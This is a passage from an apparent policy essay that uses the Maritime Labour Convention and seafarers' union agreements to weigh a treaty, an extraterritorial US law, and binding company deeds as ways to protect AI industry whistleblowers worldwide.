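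ILO experts review how states apply the treaty. They can criticise states but not punish them. In Lloyd's List's *20 years of MLC* (2026), the union leader Mark Dickinson says the ILO can make "pretty withering observations". In the same article, David Hammond of the charity Human Rights at Sea complains that states prosecute too few bad employers.

Voting for a treaty commits a government to little, and ratification took much longer than the vote. The Maritime Labour Convention could take effect only a year after at least 30 states, with at least 33 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage, had ratified it. The Philippines became the thirtieth state to ratify in August 2012. Seafarers waited more than twelve years from the first request for the treaty until it took effect.

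### Two and a half years for an amendment

Updating the older conventions was slow. Under the MLC, a state's silence counts as consent to changes in the detailed rules.

A committee of governments, shipowners and seafarers votes on each amendment. Governments have half the votes and the other two groups have a quarter each. An amendment needs two-thirds of the total and at least half the votes within each group, so governments can't force a change on either owners or seafarers. The ILO's conference must then approve it, also by two-thirds. States normally have two years to object, and the amendment fails only if more than 40 per cent of them, with at least 40 per cent of the tonnage, object. Otherwise, it binds every ratifying state that hasn't opted out six months after the objection period ends.

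The amendments of 2014, 2016 and 2018 each came into force about 31 months after the conference approved them, according to the dates in ILO's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006, as amended* (2006). The committee agreed the latest set in April 2025, the conference approved it that June, and it should take effect after a similar interval, in late December 2027.

These 2025 amendments recognise seafarers as key workers and stop ports from demanding visas for shore leave. According to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025), governments that investigate an accident at sea will have to take account of new guidelines on the fair treatment of detained seafarers. *Amendments to the Maritime Labour Convention*, a note from the shipping insurer West P&I, describes the change most useful to the engineer from Manila, which is stronger confidentiality and protection from victimisation in onboard complaint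 procedures. IHRB regrets that the amendments do not strengthen measures against illegal recruitment fees.

BIMCO says the committee will next meet in April 2028. At the usual pace, a problem discovered today would not lead to a binding amendment before the end of 2030.

National law can add further delay. The 2022 amendments came into force internationally on 23 December 2024. In *MIN 714 (M) Amendment 1*, the British government told shipowners they would not have to comply in British waters until the changes entered British law in 2025. But the regulations it lists in *MGN 706 (M) Amendment 1 MLC, 2006* are dated 2026. Dickinson worries that governments are growing tired of amendments and will start to opt out, leaving states with different versions of the treaty.

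An AI treaty would soon be out of date if its main text listed dangerous capabilities or set a threshold of computing power. Developers might release several generations of models while an amendment waited to take effect. The main text should protect anyone who reports a serious danger, and a technical committee could revise a separate list of examples every year without asking states to ratify the changes.

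### The American absence

The United States has not ratified the MLC, and in February 2026 Lloyd's List still counted it among the notable countries that had not. The US Coast Guard does not enforce the treaty on American ships or on foreign ships in American waters, according to its *Various International Agreement Certificates and Documents*.

American shipowners can't ignore the treaty altogether, because other countries inspect their ships to its standards. When the MLC came into force, the US Coast Guard offered them a certificate of voluntary compliance to show foreign inspectors. The treaty therefore influences some employers whose government hasn't ratified it. But a seafarer who reaches an American port with a complaint about unpaid wages can't ask for an MLC inspection there, and has to rely on American law, a union or the flag state.

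The maritime labour treaty could work without the United States because most of the world's merchant ships fly other flags. An AI treaty without the United States would be more like a maritime treaty without Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, because most frontier AI developers are based in California.

The absence of the United States could even stop an AI treaty from taking effect. If negotiators copied the tonnage rule and required ratifying states to together hold a third of the world's AI computing power, the other countries might never reach that threshold, because the United States probably has well over half. Negotiators would do better to count each state's share of the world economy. The treaty could then take effect among the countries where developers sell their models, even if the country where they train them did not join.

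Such a treaty would still help the London researcher. Britain would have to protect the researcher's job and accept the report, and could pass it to every other member. However, no American court would have a treaty duty to act if the parent company cancelled the researcher's shares. The treaty would also do almost nothing for the tester in San Francisco.

### What an AI treaty could contain

An AI treaty would have no eighty-year stock of conventions to consolidate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the AI they regulate, and only the European Union and Korea include a numerical threshold in their definition. Negotiators would therefore struggle to agree even on which companies the treaty covered.

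They could avoid part of that argument by writing a short treaty about people instead of models. Many countries already forbid some reprisals against whistleblowers, so the treaty could extend those laws to AI. It would need only a few firm duties. Each state would have to:

- forbid developers, their parent companies and their contractors to punish an insider for reporting a serious danger to an authority in any member state
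- accept reports from insiders who work in other member states, and answer by a deadline
- void contract terms that forbid such reports
- let a court, tribunal or agency order temporary pay within weeks of a dismissal

States could choose which body did each job, but they should not be allowed to treat a company's own hotline as "substantially equivalent" to an outside authority, because an insider may need to report the people who run the hotline. The treaty should also be hard to leave. A state can leave the Maritime Labour Convention only by giving notice during one year in every ten, which protects seafarers from a sudden change of government policy.

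It would be hard to find somebody to negotiate for AI insiders. The ITF could speak for seafarers because seafarers' unions belong to it. No comparable body represents AI researchers, and support groups such as AIWI have expertise but no members who elected them. Developers also have less reason than shipowners to want a treaty. A shipowner that pays its crew loses business to a rival that doesn't, whereas a developer may lose little when a rival silences a safety tester. It would lose something if the silence let the rival release a model months earlier, and negotiators could use that to argue for a treaty.

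### Certifying countries and verifying agreements

Some AI researchers have proposed treaties that would put pressure directly on states. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for regulating AI to an agreed standard. Member countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to them.

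Adding insider protection to that standard would give a government an economic reason to pass a good whistleblower law and enforce it. But a careful developer could lose its export market because its government had failed to protect another company's staff, just as a flag's place on a port inspectors' blacklist affects every ship that flies it. Certification would probably work best on medium-sized countries that hope to attract AI companies. It would probably work less well on the United States, because few governments would ban everything made with American AI over one tester's dismissal.

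Whistleblowers could also help enforce an agreement that limited AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists whistleblowing among ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines technical checks on chips with methods that rely on staff, including whistleblower programmes. An insider might reveal a breach that did not show up in satellite images or electricity records.

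Under a verification treaty, a government that wanted to check on a rival would have a strong reason to protect the rival's insiders, but the rival might treat them as spies. After Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents seized him abroad and he spent 18 years in prison. Seafarers who complain about their wages don't face that kind of danger. The treaty would have to oblige each state to exempt reports to the treaty's inspectors from its secrecy laws, and insiders would take a large risk by trusting a hostile government to keep that promise. Such a treaty should therefore not be the main protection for an ordinary safety tester.

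### One country's law for staff everywhere

Congress could protect an AI developer's staff worldwide without waiting for other governments. It has done something similar for workplace discrimination. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against such discrimination did not protect an American working in Saudi Arabia for an American company. Congress extended the law that year to American citizens working abroad for American companies or for foreign companies controlled by them. An employer is exempt if complying would break the law of the country where the employee works.

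An AI law could use the same test of control to reach a developer's London subsidiary. It would have to drop the citizenship condition, because the danger a researcher reports does not depend on their nationality. The researcher could then write directly to an American agency and sue the parent company in an American court, which could order the company to restore cancelled shares.

Conflicts with local employment law would be manageable. The researcher could win in California on facts that would lose an unfair dismissal claim in Britain, where the worker has to prove more. The American law should set a minimum and leave any better local right intact, as ILO conventions do. Courts could prevent double payment by deducting what the researcher had already received. American courts should also concentrate on what the parent company controls, such as shares, references and contract terms used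 throughout the group, and leave reinstatement in London to a British tribunal.

Privacy law can obstruct reporting channels even when both governments want to encourage reporting. In 2005 France's data-protection authority refused to authorise anonymous hotlines that McDonald's and another company had planned in order to comply with the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It feared people would use them to make false accusations. Later that year it issued conditions under which companies could run such hotlines. An AI law with foreign reach should let companies adapt their channels to local privacy rules, provided that insiders can still contact an outside authority.

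Secrecy and security laws are harder to reconcile. An American statute can't permit the London researcher to break British official secrets law. China's Data Security Law forbids people to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so China could prosecute an engineer in Hangzhou for a disclosure that is protected in California.

A law of this kind also depends on one government remaining willing to enforce it, and that government might even become the employer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make the development of human-level AI safer if the US government took it over. Its proposals include a channel for dissent that must resolve concerns as well as receive them, and a representative who would speak for dissenters to keep their names secret. Both would also be useful inside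 a private company, but in a secret government project they might be the only protection available, because a researcher in London would have little hope of suing the American government over classified work.

A European rule on market access would depend less on Washington, but it couldn't directly restore the researcher's shares in the Californian parent.

### How seafarers' unions enforce a contract

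Shipowners' agreements with the ITF apply across borders without a new law. The ITF (2026) counted 15,985 of them at the end of 2025, covering 412,350 seafarers. The same bulletin gives a figure of nearly 360,000 for ships under flags of convenience. Either number is about a fifth of the world's 1.9 million seafarers. Many of the agreements follow terms that the ITF negotiates with employers' groups in the International Bargaining Forum. The ITF says nearly 500 employers take part and that the latest round raised pay by 5 per cent over two years.

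The agreements work through two linked contracts. In the ITF's template *Special Agreement* (2019), the company promises the union that it will write the agreed terms into every seafarer's contract. The seafarer can then claim any money owed under those terms directly, and the union can act if the company breaks its promise. The company must let ITF representatives board the ship, talk to the crew and copy employment records. It may not ask seafarers to sign away their rights, and it must repay the union's reasonable enforcement costs. If the company defaults, the ITF can end the agreement immediately and cancel the certificate that shows the ship is covered.

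The right to board also helps to conceal who complained. The ITF says an inspector who has received a complaint can present the visit as routine and speak to the crew in private. In 2025, the ITF carried out 10,668 inspections, found problems in 8,403 of them and recovered $60.9 million in unpaid wages. That rate of problems isn't representative of the world fleet, since inspectors have good reason to visit ships likely to have problems.

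A cancelled certificate would matter little if nobody else acted on it. For *Union Networks and Global Unionism in Maritime Shipping*, Lillie (2005) drew on more than 90 interviews and conversations with union officials and employers' representatives. He concludes that shipowners accept the agreements largely because dockworkers can hold up their cargo. An owner can replace a crew with cheaper sailors from another country, but can't easily replace a port's dockworkers. The law firm BLG (2023) notes that Canada's shipping law doesn't require a union agreement, but that ITF action may still delay a ship. Companies that hire ships sometimes insist on the ITF certificate to avoid such delays.

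The Liberian-flagged *Confidence 1* arrived in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, with 12 of its Filipino crew on strike because they had not received wages since July. Local dockworkers alerted the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). The crew got their back pay, and a German union signed an agreement with the ship's German owner, according to the ITF's *Abidjan dockers' solidarity helps seafarers win back pay and first CBA*.

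In return, the standard agreement generally reserves cargo handling for dockworkers where an ITF-affiliated union is present, so a crew can't do the work more cheaply. The alliance has probably lasted because it benefits both dockworkers and crews.

The agreements are better at recovering wages than at preventing reprisals. The ITF agreement for 2026 and 2027 requires safeguards against victimisation and lets seafarers bring somebody to support them when they complain. It also says companies should stop recruiters from using blacklists, but only "as far as practicable". A company can still end a contract early with a month's notice and two months' basic pay. The longest normal contract is nine months, and the agreement gives no general right to another. If the company doesn't rehire the engineer from Manila, it may not have broken any term the union can enforce.

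### A contract for AI insiders

A developer could adapt this model by making a legally binding promise not to punish insiders who report serious dangers. Under English law it could do so in a deed, a formal document that is binding even if nobody gives anything in return. The deed could name everyone who works on the developer's models as a beneficiary, including contractors, outside evaluators and staff of subsidiaries. The Californian parent should sign it as well as the London company, so that the researcher could use the deed to recover shares.

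The deed would need to cover more than the seafarers' agreement does. It should treat an unexplained refusal to renew an evaluator's contract soon after a report as a possible reprisal, and require the company to show its reasons. It should protect reports to public authorities in any country, and name an independent person who can hear a concern first. An independent body should be able to inspect severance agreements regularly, even if no one has complained.

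Arbitration could give insiders a fast way to invoke the promise. Many arbitration rules allow an emergency arbitrator to give a temporary decision within about two weeks, and most countries have agreed to enforce final awards from abroad. The deed should let insiders choose between arbitration and court and publish the result, so that a company can't use arbitration to keep its conduct secret.

Insurance could pay the researcher while the case continued. Under the MLC, shipowners must have cover that pays abandoned crews up to four months' wages, and the crew can claim from the insurer when the owner doesn't answer. A developer could buy similar cover for dismissed insiders. IHRB suggests insurers charge shipowners less if they follow the rules on rest and more if they don't. An AI insurer could likewise charge companies less if they have good reporting channels. But insurers and investors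 may prefer a warning to stay private if publicity would cost them money, so they shouldn't decide whether a report was justified.

Large customers are the closest equivalent to the companies that hire ships. A government department or a bank could refuse to buy from a developer that had not signed the deed. The customer would lose little by asking, and the developer could satisfy all such customers with one promise. This pressure would work less well if only one or two companies made the model a customer needed.

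AI insiders have no equivalent of the dockworkers who can delay a ship, but the best-paid staff have considerable bargaining power. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Google's offer to drop some restrictions for new staff also followed a protest by its researchers. If staff at a frontier developer made a binding deed a condition of staying, the company would find it hard to refuse.

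AI company staff might not support everyone in this way. OpenAI's staff were defending a chief executive whose return would also protect the value of their shares. They could be less willing to support a contractor whose warning delayed a profitable model. Dockworkers help crews partly because the agreement protects their own jobs. A campaign for AI insiders should therefore include things that all staff want, such as secure ownership of shares they have earned and an end to lifelong bans on criticism.

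An obvious weakness of contracts is that the worst employers don't have to sign them. A shipowner who doesn't want an ITF agreement can sometimes trade in ports where dockworkers have little power, and an AI developer can hire people who don't ask awkward questions. A developer that did sign could also let the deed expire, so it should run for several years and continue to protect anyone who reported a danger before it ended.

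### The London researcher under each design

In the table's scenario, the London subsidiary dismissed the researcher after they reported the dangerous model. The home state is the United States, where the parent company is based. The times are rough estimates.

| | Treaty like the MLC | American law covering staff abroad | Binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | A British authority, which can share it with other members | An American agency | The independent person named in the deed, or a public authority |
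| Who can order relief | A British tribunal against the subsidiary; an American court against the parent if the United States has joined | An American agency or court, mainly against the parent | An arbitrator or court, against every company that signed |
| How soon the protection could exist | About ten years | One or two years, if Congress is willing | A few months |
| How soon relief could follow a dismissal | Weeks, if the treaty requires temporary pay | Months or years, unless the law allows early orders | About two weeks for a temporary decision |
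| If the home state refuses to cooperate | The British job claim survives, but the claim for shares may fail | The protection largely fails | The promise survives, and the researcher can pursue the company's assets in other countries |

The contract is the fastest option and doesn't depend on the US government's goodwill. Its main disadvantage is that an arbitrator can order the company to pay the researcher but can't test the model or stop its release. The independent person can warn the company's board, and would then have to go to a public authority with the power to act. A treaty would be much better at getting the warning to such an authority in every member state.

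An American law would be the most useful of the three for staff in California and for anyone whose shares come from the parent company. It would also bind developers that refused to sign a deed. But Congress hasn't yet passed even the bill that would protect insiders in the United States, so the London researcher shouldn't count on worldwide coverage soon.

Contracts are a sensible first step because staff and customers can demand them now and nobody has to give up an existing right. The contracts should be public and use nearly the same wording. Legislators could then copy terms that companies had already tried, and a developer that had bound itself would have a reason to support a law that bound its competitors.
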